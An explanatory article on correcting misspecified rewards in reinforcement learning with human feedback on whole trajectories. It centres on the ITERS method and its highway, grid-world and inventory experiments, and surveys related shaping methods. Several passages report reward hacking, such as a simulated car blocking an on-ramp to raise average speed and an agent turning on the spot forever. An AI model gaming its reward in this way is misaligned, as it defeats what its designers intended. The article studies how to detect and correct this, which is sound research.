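# Human feedback on whole trajectories as a reward-shaping signal between training iterations in reinforcement learning

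## What problem does feedback on whole runs address?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings a larger total. A human designer normally writes the reward function, the rule that produces those numbers. Designers often get this rule wrong, and the agent then learns behaviour nobody wanted. One remedy is to pause training at intervals so that people can watch complete runs of the agent and judge them. A learning algorithm turns their judgements into an extra term, which is added to the written reward when training resumes.

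### A car that changes lanes too often

A simulated car makes the vocabulary concrete. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, trained one to drive on a four-lane highway as a test of ITERS, their method for correcting a reward between rounds of training. At each time step the simulator supplies a *state*: the car's position and speed, and the same figures for the four nearest vehicles. The agent then picks an *action*, which here means changing lane, speeding up, slowing down or doing nothing. A *policy* assigns each action a probability in each state, and training consists of adjusting it. One drive from start to finish is a *trajectory*, or run: the states and actions in the order in which they happened. The *return* of a run $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards,

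$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$ is the last step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (at $\gamma=1$ they all count equally). Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. Only the total matters, so a policy that gives up reward at one step to gain more later will win.

The car's reward has one term for avoiding other vehicles and one for keeping to a safe speed. According to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021), collision and speed are the most common terms for safety and efficiency in driving rewards. The car's reward has no term for lane changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every step at a good speed earns 1 point and a crash loses 20. A forty-step drive at a good speed without a crash then has a return of 40, whether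 the car kept its lane or switched fifteen times. If weaving past a slow lorry gives the car even one more step at a good speed, weaving earns a higher return than staying in lane.

The function the designer wrote is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the function that would express what the designer wants, and outside experiments nobody has it. (Researchers write one down in order to simulate human judges and to score results.) Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a usable definition of error. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $r$, and $\hat r$ for the proxy. The proxy is *misspecified* if

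$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_{r}),$$

that is, if the best policy by the proxy scores worse on the true reward than the best policy by the true reward. By this test a proxy can have wrong numbers all over the place and still be fine, provided its best policy is as good as the one the designer was after.

Whether the missing lane-change term is an error depends on whose preferences define the true reward. Gajcin and colleagues simulated a user who objects to more than two lane changes within five steps. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a penalty on lane changes can also discourage good driving, such as moving away from a neighbouring car that is behaving erratically.

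*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent scores well on a misspecified proxy by doing something its designers did not intend. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies across four simulated tasks and found that five led to a drop in true reward. In one of the five, the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average velocity. Small neural networks learned to merge the car onto the highway. Larger ones learned to stop it permanently on the on-ramp, because merging slows the far more numerous cars already on the road. This raised average velocity but also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations. Another of the five proxies put too small a penalty on lane changes. In most of these tasks, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, so checking whether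 they usually moved together would have given a designer little warning.

Knox and colleagues consider the word "hacking" unfair because it suggests that the agent misbehaved, when it optimised the reward it was given. DeepMind (2020) likewise attributes such behaviour to how the task was specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, so the reward needs to be fixed.

### The manual routine

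Designers usually make that repair by hand. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward to remove whatever encouraged the bad behaviour, and train again. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published work on reinforcement learning for driving how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had tuned weights or revised terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

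The routine often goes wrong. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a small grid world in which an agent should keep itself fed, but can eat only when it is not thirsty. The experts chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. For 53% of their reward functions, the best policy under the reward departed substantially from what the expert intended. For example, an expert might reward the state "hungry but not thirsty" because drinking is a useful step towards eating. If that state earns at least as much as being fed, the best policy is to walk to the water and drink for the rest of the episode. Booth and colleagues also found that most of the experts treated the reward as a grade for each action in its state, although the algorithm adds the grades up.

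Tuning a reward until one algorithm behaves well also risks overfitting, where the reward works only for that algorithm or its settings. 68% of the experts ended up with such a reward. Knox and colleagues are therefore wary of the whole practice, but they make an exception when watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of good performance and the edit only records that new understanding. For example, a designer might never have thought about lane changes until the car began to weave.

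Gajcin and colleagues say they aim to automate this routine. The person still watches and judges the runs, but an algorithm edits the reward. The person therefore no longer has to translate a wish into numbers that add up correctly, which is the step where the experts in the grid world failed. Automation may not remove the overfitting, because the person is still judging runs produced by one particular algorithm.

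### Why recognising is easier than writing

To write a reward for driving, someone has to list everything that matters in a drive, find a way to measure each item, and decide how to weight the items against each other. The list in Knox and colleagues includes progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. If an item is left out, the reward treats it as irrelevant. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, add that users have only an implicit understanding of their own objective, so they may be unable to write down the full list. A person can see that a car swerves too much without listing, measuring or weighting these items.

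Knox and colleagues showed how wide the gap can be by comparing two imagined drives. In one, the car drives properly until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. They calculated the return of each drive under nine published reward functions, and the crash had the higher return under seven of them. Presumably, none of the specialists who wrote those functions would have picked the crash if shown the two drives side by side.

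People also need less skill to judge a behaviour than to demonstrate it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons. Nobody could have steered the robot through the backflip by hand, and a formula for a good backflip is not easy to write.

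If a person prefers one drive to another, any reward function that ranks them the other way round has a fault, but, as Knox and colleagues note, the disagreement alone does not show how serious the fault is.

### Replacing, speeding up, correcting

Researchers have put human feedback to three quite different uses, and results for one do not carry over to the others.

Feedback can replace the written reward. Christiano and colleagues hid the task's reward from the agent and trained it on a reward learned entirely from people's choices between short clips of its behavior. The raters spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and judged less than 1% of what the agent did. This spares designers from writing a reward, but people must then convey everything through feedback, including the parts a designer could have written in a minute, such as "do not crash".

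Feedback can also speed up learning when the task's reward is assumed to be correct. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) combined a trainer's signals with the reward that the task already provided. The trainer's signals serve the same goal as the reward and help the agent reach it in fewer attempts.

The remaining use, and the main subject from here on, is correcting a reward that is wrong. In this case the person's judgement contradicts the reward, as when the car earns full reward for a drive that the viewer rejects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the true reward as a proxy plus a correction, and observe that a proxy whose best policy is very poor may need changes at only a few points. The car's reward already covers speed and collisions, so people have to supply only the objection to weaving.

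Gajcin and colleagues present ITERS as the first method to use human feedback in this way, though earlier work had the same aim. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) considers a robot whose designer never thought about lava and so wrote a reward that takes arbitrary values there. Its approach treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer meant. A 2018 successor asked users to choose between candidate reward functions. Gajcin and colleagues object that this requires users to know all the possible reward terms beforehand and understand how each affects behaviour. Users don't need that knowledge to judge a drive.

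### From single actions to whole runs

The early systems collected reactions to single actions. Knox and Stone proposed the *TAMER* framework (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008 and reported experiments with lay trainers in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. From these presses the agent learns a model $\hat H(s,a)$, which predicts how the trainer would react to action $a$ in state $s$, and it takes the action with the highest predicted reaction. It ignores the environment's reward. It also does not add up future reactions, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term consequences before pressing the key.

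Agents learned quickly this way. When nine people trained agents to play Tetris, the agents cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game, while other learning methods had cleared five or none. But their performance peaked far below that of algorithms that search over policies directly, which reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

A further experiment showed that single actions can be hard to judge. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to react to one action before the next. Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over the agent's actions between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, so in practice the trainers were already judging short stretches of behaviour.

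MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, questioned the assumption that a trainer's reaction depends only on the action. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells, and to rate every step on a scale from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the last round every dog took the same passable route, and people graded it on improvement. The first step earned an average of +9.8 from people who had seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 from those who had seen it behave passably and −10.8 from those who had seen it behave well.

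Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore reads feedback as advice relative to the current policy. In technical terms it treats a reaction as an estimate of the *advantage*,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return to expect from following $\pi$ straight away. Once a good action has become habit the difference shrinks to zero, which matches the way trainers stop praising what they have come to expect. The finding is awkward for anyone who hopes to add raw reactions to a reward function: a fixed function of state and action cannot give the same step a plus on Monday and a minus on Tuesday. Judging whole runs is no automatic cure, since a viewer may well mark a mediocre drive kindly after ten terrible ones. Showing two runs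 together at least gives every viewer the same point of reference.

Gajcin and colleagues moved to feedback on longer stretches for a more basic reason. Feedback on single actions, which they also find in FRESH, a later method for shaping rewards, depends on a person knowing the right action in every state, and in driving a person often does not. A small change of speed at one moment is neither good nor bad, and only a series of increases adds up to dangerous driving. The simulated user's complaint about lanes, "more than two changes in five steps", also describes a sequence. The car's state holds positions and speeds at one instant and no record of the lanes the car occupied before, so a label on one action in one state cannot express that complaint.

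A scheme that needs a judgement on every action also demands more effort than trainers will sustain throughout training. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) cites several TAMER studies in which trainers gave a lot of feedback early on and very little afterwards.

Researchers have moved back and forth between whole trajectories and short clips. Christiano and colleagues cite work from 2012 that asked for preferences between whole trajectories, but they used clips of one or two seconds. They found that people compare such clips almost as quickly as single states, and that comparisons of clips help much more than comparisons of states. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues returned to full trajectories because standard assumptions about how people compare short segments may be wrong. Longer trajectories still have a drawback, since a viewer who rejects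 a forty-step drive doesn't tell the algorithm which steps were at fault.

### From a comparison to a number

Comparisons need a rule that connects them to rewards, and most work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers run $\tau_1$ to run $\tau_2$ as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))}}.$$

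If the first run's return is higher by 1, the person prefers it with a probability of about 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. To learn the reward function from people's choices, an algorithm adjusts it until the probabilities it implies fit those choices as closely as possible.

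In the invented example above, the steady drive and the weaving drive both had a return of 40, so the model predicts an even split. If viewers choose the steady drive nearly every time, the proxy fits their choices badly, and the algorithm can improve the fit only by changing the reward so that the two returns differ. The formula also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when one run is far better than the other. Real raters make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model by assuming 10% of answers are random.

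## How does a marked run become a penalty in the next training iteration?

In ITERS, a viewer watches one run at a time and marks stretches that look wrong. Because the viewer doesn't compare two runs, ITERS does not need the Bradley-Terry formula. It counts the marks and trains a neural network to predict how often a viewer would have marked any given stretch. In the next training iteration, ITERS multiplies this prediction by a weight and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

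### Watching, marking and explaining

Gajcin and colleagues first train their agent on the proxy reward as usual. The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of every action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, though they say any learning algorithm would work. After $k$ steps (10,000 for the car), training stops and the half-trained agent completes a number of runs. The program then shows the user the $m$ runs with the highest return under the current reward, with $m = 10$ in every experiment. A half-trained agent still acts partly at random, so a random sample would contain many mistakes that further training removes anyway. A fault in one of the best runs is more worrying, since the agent earned a high return despite it or because of it.

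The user marks the first and last step of an unwanted stretch. The network needs inputs of a fixed size, so the program clips stretches longer than $l$ steps (five for the car), pads shorter ones with random states and actions, and stores the real length with each one.

The user can also explain the mark, in one of three ways. An explanation by feature picks out one of the numbers in the state, such as the car's speed. An explanation by action picks out the actions along the stretch, such as the steering moves. The last option is a counting rule in the style of a database query. For example, a user who dislikes constant changes of speed could write

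$$\text{COUNT}[v(s_t)\neq v(s_{t-1})]>c_{\max},$$

where $v(s_t)$ is the car's speed at step $t$ and $c_{\max}$ is the number of changes the user will put up with.

Training then resumes for another $k$ steps on the corrected reward. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied or the program reaches a preset number of iterations, $n$.

### One mark, ten thousand examples

A network learns very little from a single marked stretch. The car's state has 25 numbers (five for the car itself and five for each of four neighbours), so a five-step stretch has 125, plus the actions. One example doesn't show which of these relate to what the viewer objected to.

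The program uses the user's explanation to fill this gap. If the user points to the car's position across the road, the program keeps those five values, adds a tiny amount of noise to them and replaces the other features with random values. It creates $p$ variants of each mark this way, with $p$ set to 10,000 throughout. The variants have little in common except the weaving, so the network is likely to connect the mark with weaving. If the user points to the actions, the program keeps those instead. If the user gives a counting rule, it generates random stretches that satisfy the rule.

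Gajcin and colleagues took this idea from EXPAND (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020, *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*), a method that uses labels on single actions in video games. A trainer labels an action good or bad and draws boxes around the parts of the screen that matter for that judgment. In a driving scene, the trainer might label braking good and draw a box around the stop sign. The program then makes copies of the image with everything outside the boxes blurred to varying degrees, and gives each copy the same label as the original.

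A good label trains the agent to rate that action at least as highly as any other. A bad label pushes the action's value at least a fixed margin below that of the best alternative. Both labels apply to the blurred copies as well as the original screen. A further term in the training objective holds the agent's estimates steady when only irrelevant parts of the picture change:

$$L_I=\operatorname{mean}_{i,a}\,\bigl|Q(s,a)-Q(s'_i,a)\bigr| .$$

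Here $s'_i$ is the $i$-th blurred copy of the screen $s$, and the mean runs over all copies and all actions $a$. The term is zero if blurring the background leaves every estimate unchanged.

Guan and colleagues tested this on a small taxi game and four Atari games, mostly with a simulated trainer. In the taxi game and Pong, the agent that received explanations came close to the best possible play with 35% fewer labels than agents trained on labels alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, explanations did not improve on labels alone. Blurring the whole screen or cropping it at random did not help, and in some games it made performance worse. This suggests that the improvement came from the trainer's knowledge of what mattered rather than from the extra altered images.

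They also ran a small trial with human trainers on a driving game, with three runs per method and at most 30 minutes of interaction in each. Trainers who only labelled actions gave 2,405 labels on average. Those who also explained their labels gave 2,026, about a sixth fewer, but the agent still learned markedly better. The software made explaining easy by outlining the lanes and cars automatically, so trainers mostly had to deselect what was irrelevant.

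Gajcin and colleagues extended explanations from single steps to stretches of a trajectory, and from pictures to actions and counting rules. They did not run ITERS without explanations, so the evidence that explanations save effort comes from EXPAND, where the labels concern single actions and the environment's reward is correct.

Random values also carry a risk that blurring mostly avoids. In the variants of a marked drive, the four neighbouring cars have arbitrary positions and speeds, while the unmarked examples come from real drives. A network could separate the two groups by this difference alone, without using the lanes, and would then predict almost no marks for a real drive full of weaving. The car did learn to weave less, so the problem cannot have been severe enough to stop the feedback from working. Gajcin and colleagues list more realistic variants as future work.

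### How marks add up

Before asking for any feedback, the program trains a separate agent fully on the proxy reward and stores its runs with a count of zero, as examples of behaviour nobody has objected to. Some of these runs will contain the fault the user later complains about, so when the user marks a stretch, the program finds stored stretches that match it on the feature or action in the explanation and adds one to their counts. It also stores the new variants. Each variant starts at one or, if it matches an earlier stretch, at that stretch's earlier count plus one. The count is therefore the number of iterations in which the user objected to this kind of behaviour. The network $R_s$, which Gajcin and colleagues call the reward shaping model, learns to predict the count from the stretch.

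During training, the network reads the agent's most recent steps and its output changes the reward. Gajcin and colleagues write this as the proxy reward *plus* $\lambda R_s$. Taken literally, the formula would pay the car for weaving, because $R_s$ predicts a number of complaints, which is zero or more. Their text calls the term a penalty that grows with the number of marks, so a minus sign must enter somewhere. With the minus written out, the reward is

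$$r_t=R_{env}(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,R_s(\text{last } l \text{ steps up to } t),\qquad \lambda>0,$$

where $R_{env}$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$, the shaping weight, sets how much each predicted mark costs. In the first iteration there are no marks yet, so $R_s$ is zero and the agent trains on the proxy alone.

The invented driving reward, with 1 point for each step at a good speed, shows how repeated marks change the outcome. Suppose the car gets past a slow lorry by changing lane at steps 10, 11 and 12, and this gains it one extra step at a good speed. The penalty applies at every step whose five-step window contains all three changes, which means steps 12, 13 and 14. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the user has objected in one iteration, the manoeuvre costs 3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 points. It gains 1 point, so weaving still pays and the car carries on. The user marks it again in the next iteration and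 the cost rises to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.2. After the fourth iteration with marks, weaving loses points. (This leaves out discounting and assumes that the network predicts the counts exactly.)

The user never has to decide how many points weaving should lose. The penalty rises only while weaving appears among the best runs. But the counts can only go up, so a user who marks a harmless manoeuvre by mistake, or later changes their mind, cannot undo the mark. The user also cannot mark a stretch as good.

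The network computes the penalty from several steps, but the agent picks its action from the current state, which has no record of earlier lanes. Gajcin and colleagues do not describe giving the agent any memory. Without memory, an agent cannot learn "no third change within five steps", because it cannot tell whether it has just made two. At best, it can learn to change lanes less often in general, which would also mean fewer of the single changes that the user never minded. The inventory task in their experiments has the same problem, because the agent observes only its current stock, not how many orders it has placed that week.

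### The three experiments

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on a small grid world, highway driving and managing a shop's stock. In each task, a fixed rule stood in for the user. For comparison, they trained one agent on the proxy reward alone and another on the true reward, which ITERS never used during training. They ran each value of $\lambda$ with three random seeds and averaged the results.

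| | Grid world | Highway | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the proxy reward | A cost for turning | A cost for changing lanes | The cost of deliveries |
| What the simulated user marked | Four turns in a row | More than two lane changes in five steps | More than five orders in seven days |
| Explanation attached to the mark | The four turning actions | The car's position across the road | The counting rule itself |
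| Training | 50 iterations of 20,000 steps | 50 iterations of 10,000 steps | 30 iterations of 10,000 steps |
| Values of λ tried | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Best λ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Marked stretches at the best λ (average) | 3 | 123.33 | 4.34 |
| Runs shown, if all iterations took place | 500 | 500 | 300 |

In the grid world, an agent on a 5 × 5 board must reach a goal by stepping forward or turning 90 degrees clockwise. The proxy reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning. Walking to a goal three steps away therefore totals −2, while turning on the spot totals 0, so an agent trained on this reward turns forever. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, ITERS performed comparably to the agent trained on the true reward within its 50 iterations, after three marks on average.

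Three marks are enough to make continued turning on the spot worse than walking. At a weight of 0.1, they make a penalty of about 0.3, which an agent that keeps turning receives at almost every step. After roughly thirty steps, these penalties add up to a greater loss than the longest walk on the board, which takes eight steps forward and earns −7.

With $\lambda$ at 0.01 or 0.05, the agent did not reach that level in 50 iterations. The largest value, 0.2, was slower than 0.1, and Gajcin and colleagues suspect that it penalized nearly every action. In principle, a small $\lambda$ should only delay the correction, because each further mark raises the count. They report the number of marks only for the best $\lambda$, so it is unclear whether the slow settings needed more iterations or the simulated user ran out of things to mark.

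The inventory agent orders stock each day for two weeks, and customers want 30 items a day on average. The proxy reward counts sales, the price of the stock and a penalty for running short. It has no delivery charge, so ordering every day costs no more than ordering the same amount in two batches. For three of the four values of $\lambda$, ITERS did as well as the agent trained on the true reward, and it reached that level fastest at 0.5. At 0.01 it did better than the proxy-trained agent but not as well as the one trained on the true reward.

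The highway result is the hardest to interpret because Gajcin and colleagues plot lane changes instead of the true reward. The agents' scores differed too little to show up on a graph, which they attribute to the way the task scales its rewards. With $\lambda$ at 2, the correction reduced lane changes, which the simulated user disliked, to the level of the agent trained on the true reward. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 1, they did not fall enough. But a count of lane changes doesn't show whether the car still avoided crashes and kept a good speed, since a car can also avoid changing lanes by staying behind a slow lorry.

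This task also needed far more marks than the other two. The simulated user marked every offending stretch in the runs it was shown, about 2.5 per iteration. Gajcin and colleagues explain that a car can weave in many ways, and that continuous positions make it harder for the network to generalise from one to the next.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

The simulated users applied the same rule in every iteration, and their explanations were always exactly right. Human judges' standards drift, as MacGlashan and colleagues found when people graded a virtual dog on its improvement. Drift would matter a great deal in ITERS, because the size of the penalty depends on how many times the user objects. If a user stopped marking runs because the car weaved less than before, the penalty would stop growing while it was still too small.

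In the inventory test, the user's explanation is already a complete rule against placing more than five orders in seven days. Anyone who can write that rule can also write a reward term that subtracts points when it is broken, with no need for marks, variants or a network. ITERS would still help to set the size of the penalty, but that is much less useful than working out what the user dislikes. The highway test is closer to the real problem, because the user points to the car's position across the road and the network has to learn which patterns of movement the user objects to.

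Gajcin and colleagues did not test ITERS against rival methods because, they argued, earlier methods assume that feedback agrees with the environment's reward. But Christiano and colleagues had already trained agents on feedback with the task's reward hidden, so a faulty proxy reward could not have misled their method. A hand-written penalty would also have been a useful comparison. Without such comparisons, the experiments show that ITERS can work, but not that it takes less effort than the alternatives.

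The researchers chose $\lambda$ by hand, picking the value whose agent came closest to the one trained on the true reward. A real user has no true reward to compare against and would have to judge by watching the agents. The best value in one task was 20 times the best value in another. In the highway and inventory tasks, the best value was also the largest they tried, so a larger one might have done better. Each value also requires its own full course of feedback, so a person who wanted to try four values in the grid world might have to watch 2,000 runs.

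The effort figures include only the number of marks, but a person spends most of the time watching runs. Watching ten runs in each of 50 iterations means watching 500 runs, and in the grid world only about three of them would have led to a mark. A user could save much of this time by stopping once the behaviour looks right, but the exact saving is unknown because no person took part.

Gajcin and colleagues named a user study of ITERS as future work, but neither a user study nor an independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Gajcin's doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists the ITERS paper under the proceedings of the 2023 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence but does not include it in the thesis. The user studies in the thesis test ways of explaining an agent's behaviour to people. One method did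 well on computed measures and participants rated it highly, but the study found no significant effect on how well they understood the agent. A method can evidently do well on computed measures and still do little for its users, so the simulated results for ITERS also need to be tested with users.

### Was ITERS the first?

Gajcin and colleagues' claim that ITERS was the first method of its kind is too broad. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already listed inverse reward design among the interactive methods that reduce reward hacking, and a learned penalty for missing objectives appeared in 2020.

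To infer the true reward from the proxy, *Inverse Reward Design* assumes that a designer tests a reward in some training environment and settles on one that produces good behaviour there. Rewards in this model are weighted sums of features of a run, such as how much grass a robot crosses. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights the designer wrote and $w^*$ for the true ones, the probability of writing $\tilde w$ is

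$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\tau)\,]\big),$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ lists the features of a run $\tau$, the average is over runs of an agent that follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each candidate $w^*$.

In the lava example, the training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. Because the proxy therefore gives no information about lava, the method allows for weights that make lava harmless and weights that make it disastrous, and the robot plans for the worst of them. On test maps with 5% lava, it drove into the lava less often than a robot that treated the proxy as the true reward. It avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor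 readings. The drawback is that such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a giant pot of gold.

This scheme does not use feedback on behaviour, because no person watches the robot. It also assumes that the proxy works well in training. The weaving car breaks that assumption, because its fault is already visible during training. If the scheme were applied to the car, it would treat the weaving as evidence that the designer likes weaving.

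*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the designer's single choice of a reward with a series of small questions for the designer to answer. In the paper's example, Alice is training an assistant to book flights. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In the training data, penalising stopovers is enough to make the assistant pick the right flight, so she never notices that her reward has no penalty for overnight flights, and the assistant later books one. With the active method, she would choose between two candidate rewards, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Her answer would reveal the missing preference, even though neither flight is the best one on offer.

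The program picks the questions whose answers should give the most information about the true reward. In tests with simulated designers, on flight booking and a small navigation task, even small questions chosen at random outperformed the original method after as few as five answers. Questions chosen for how informative their answers should be did better still. In another version, the user sets the weight of one or a few features while the program holds the rest fixed.

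Mindermann and colleagues designed this method's questions so that Alice could answer them by looking at the resulting runs, without knowing the reward terms. Gajcin and colleagues' objection that users must understand every reward term is therefore only partly right. But somebody still has to supply a set of candidate rewards that includes the missing objective, and the method cannot find the weight of a feature that never occurs in training. ITERS needs no list of candidates, but its users must point to the right feature when they explain a mark.

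The closest forerunner to ITERS appeared three years earlier, in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) studied how an agent already in use could correct an incomplete reward by learning a penalty for side effects its designer did not foresee, either from human feedback or from its own exploration. ITERS adds its penalty to the original objective, so a large enough penalty can override anything in the proxy. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead put the original task first and let the agent sacrifice only a set amount of it, called the slack, to avoid side effects. This protects the original task from an excessive penalty, but it is less suitable when the original objective is itself wrong, as in the grid world, where the proxy's best policy is to turn on the spot.

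The two methods also target different faults. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which learns a penalty in the same tradition, defines negative side effects as immediate effects of an agent's actions. Three lane changes in five steps are not the immediate effect of any one action. There is therefore a good case for the narrower claim that ITERS is new in letting people correct a reward by marking and explaining stretches of several steps.

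## When does an added term change what the agent learns?

Designers were adding terms to rewards long before ITERS, mostly to speed up learning, and these terms sometimes made the agent behave worse. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded the agent for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop because it could collect that reward again on every lap. The extra reward had changed which policy was best. Most designers want to prevent such a change, but a designer whose original reward is faulty needs the added term to shift the best policy towards the intended behaviour.

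### Terms that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such accidents to the form of the added term and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. The distance to the goal with a minus sign is a common choice. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns

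$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. Without discounting, riding away from the goal costs exactly what riding towards it earned, so a full lap earns nothing.

Over a whole run, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^{H+1}\Phi(s_{H+1})-\Phi(s_0).$$

When the shaping terms are summed over a run, the potentials between the first and last states cancel. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the final state's potential must be zero in a task that ends. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

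A constructed example shows what this means for a faulty reward. Take the ITERS grid world again, with the goal eight steps away, at most 100 steps in a run and no discounting. Turning on the spot earns 0 and walking to the goal earns −8 + 1 = −7, so spinning is better by 7 points. Now add a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. The walker gains 1 point on each of its eight steps and finishes with 1. The spinner gains nothing until time runs out, when its potential jumps from −8 to 0 and pays 8 points. Spinning still wins by 7. (If the programmer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the spinner never receives those 8 points and walking wins by 1 to 0. The bug would repair this particular reward by luck.)

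Such a term can still make learning faster. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential therefore works like a first guess that experience later overrides. In the grid world, a good first guess might send the agent towards the goal for a while, but with enough training the agent would go back to spinning.

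Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term that isn't potential-based can make the agent learn a worse policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. So a corrective term can't be potential-based. But other terms can also fail to change the best policy in a given task, for example when a penalty is too small. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that leave a given task's best policies unchanged. This set is larger than the set of potential-based terms.

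### How strong must the correction be?

ITERS subtracts $\lambda$ times the predicted marks from the proxy reward. Write $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for a policy's average return under the proxy, as before, and $M(\pi)$ for the predicted marks it collects in an average run, added up over every window of recent steps (and discounted in the same way, if there is discounting). Training now looks for the policy with the highest $J_{\hat r}(\pi)-\lambda M(\pi)$. The wanted policy $\pi_w$ therefore beats the unwanted policy $\pi_u$ exactly when

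$$\lambda\,\bigl[M(\pi_u)-M(\pi_w)\bigr] > J_{\hat r}(\pi_u)-J_{\hat r}(\pi_w).$$

The right side is what the unwanted behaviour gains under the proxy. The left side is what its extra marks cost.

In the constructed grid world, the right side of the condition is 7. Suppose the network recognises four turns in a row perfectly and the user has objected in $m$ iterations. The first four-turn window ends at step 4, so a hundred turns contain 97 of them. The walk contains none. The condition becomes $97\lambda m>7$, so $\lambda m$ must exceed 7/97, or about 0.072. Objections in one iteration are enough at $\lambda=0.1$, in two iterations at 0.05 and in eight at 0.01.

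In the ITERS experiment, the two smaller weights were still not enough after 50 iterations. Discounting may be part of the reason, since most of the 97 penalties come long after an eight-step walk would have ended. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the threshold from the same calculation is about 0.72, ten times the value without discounting.

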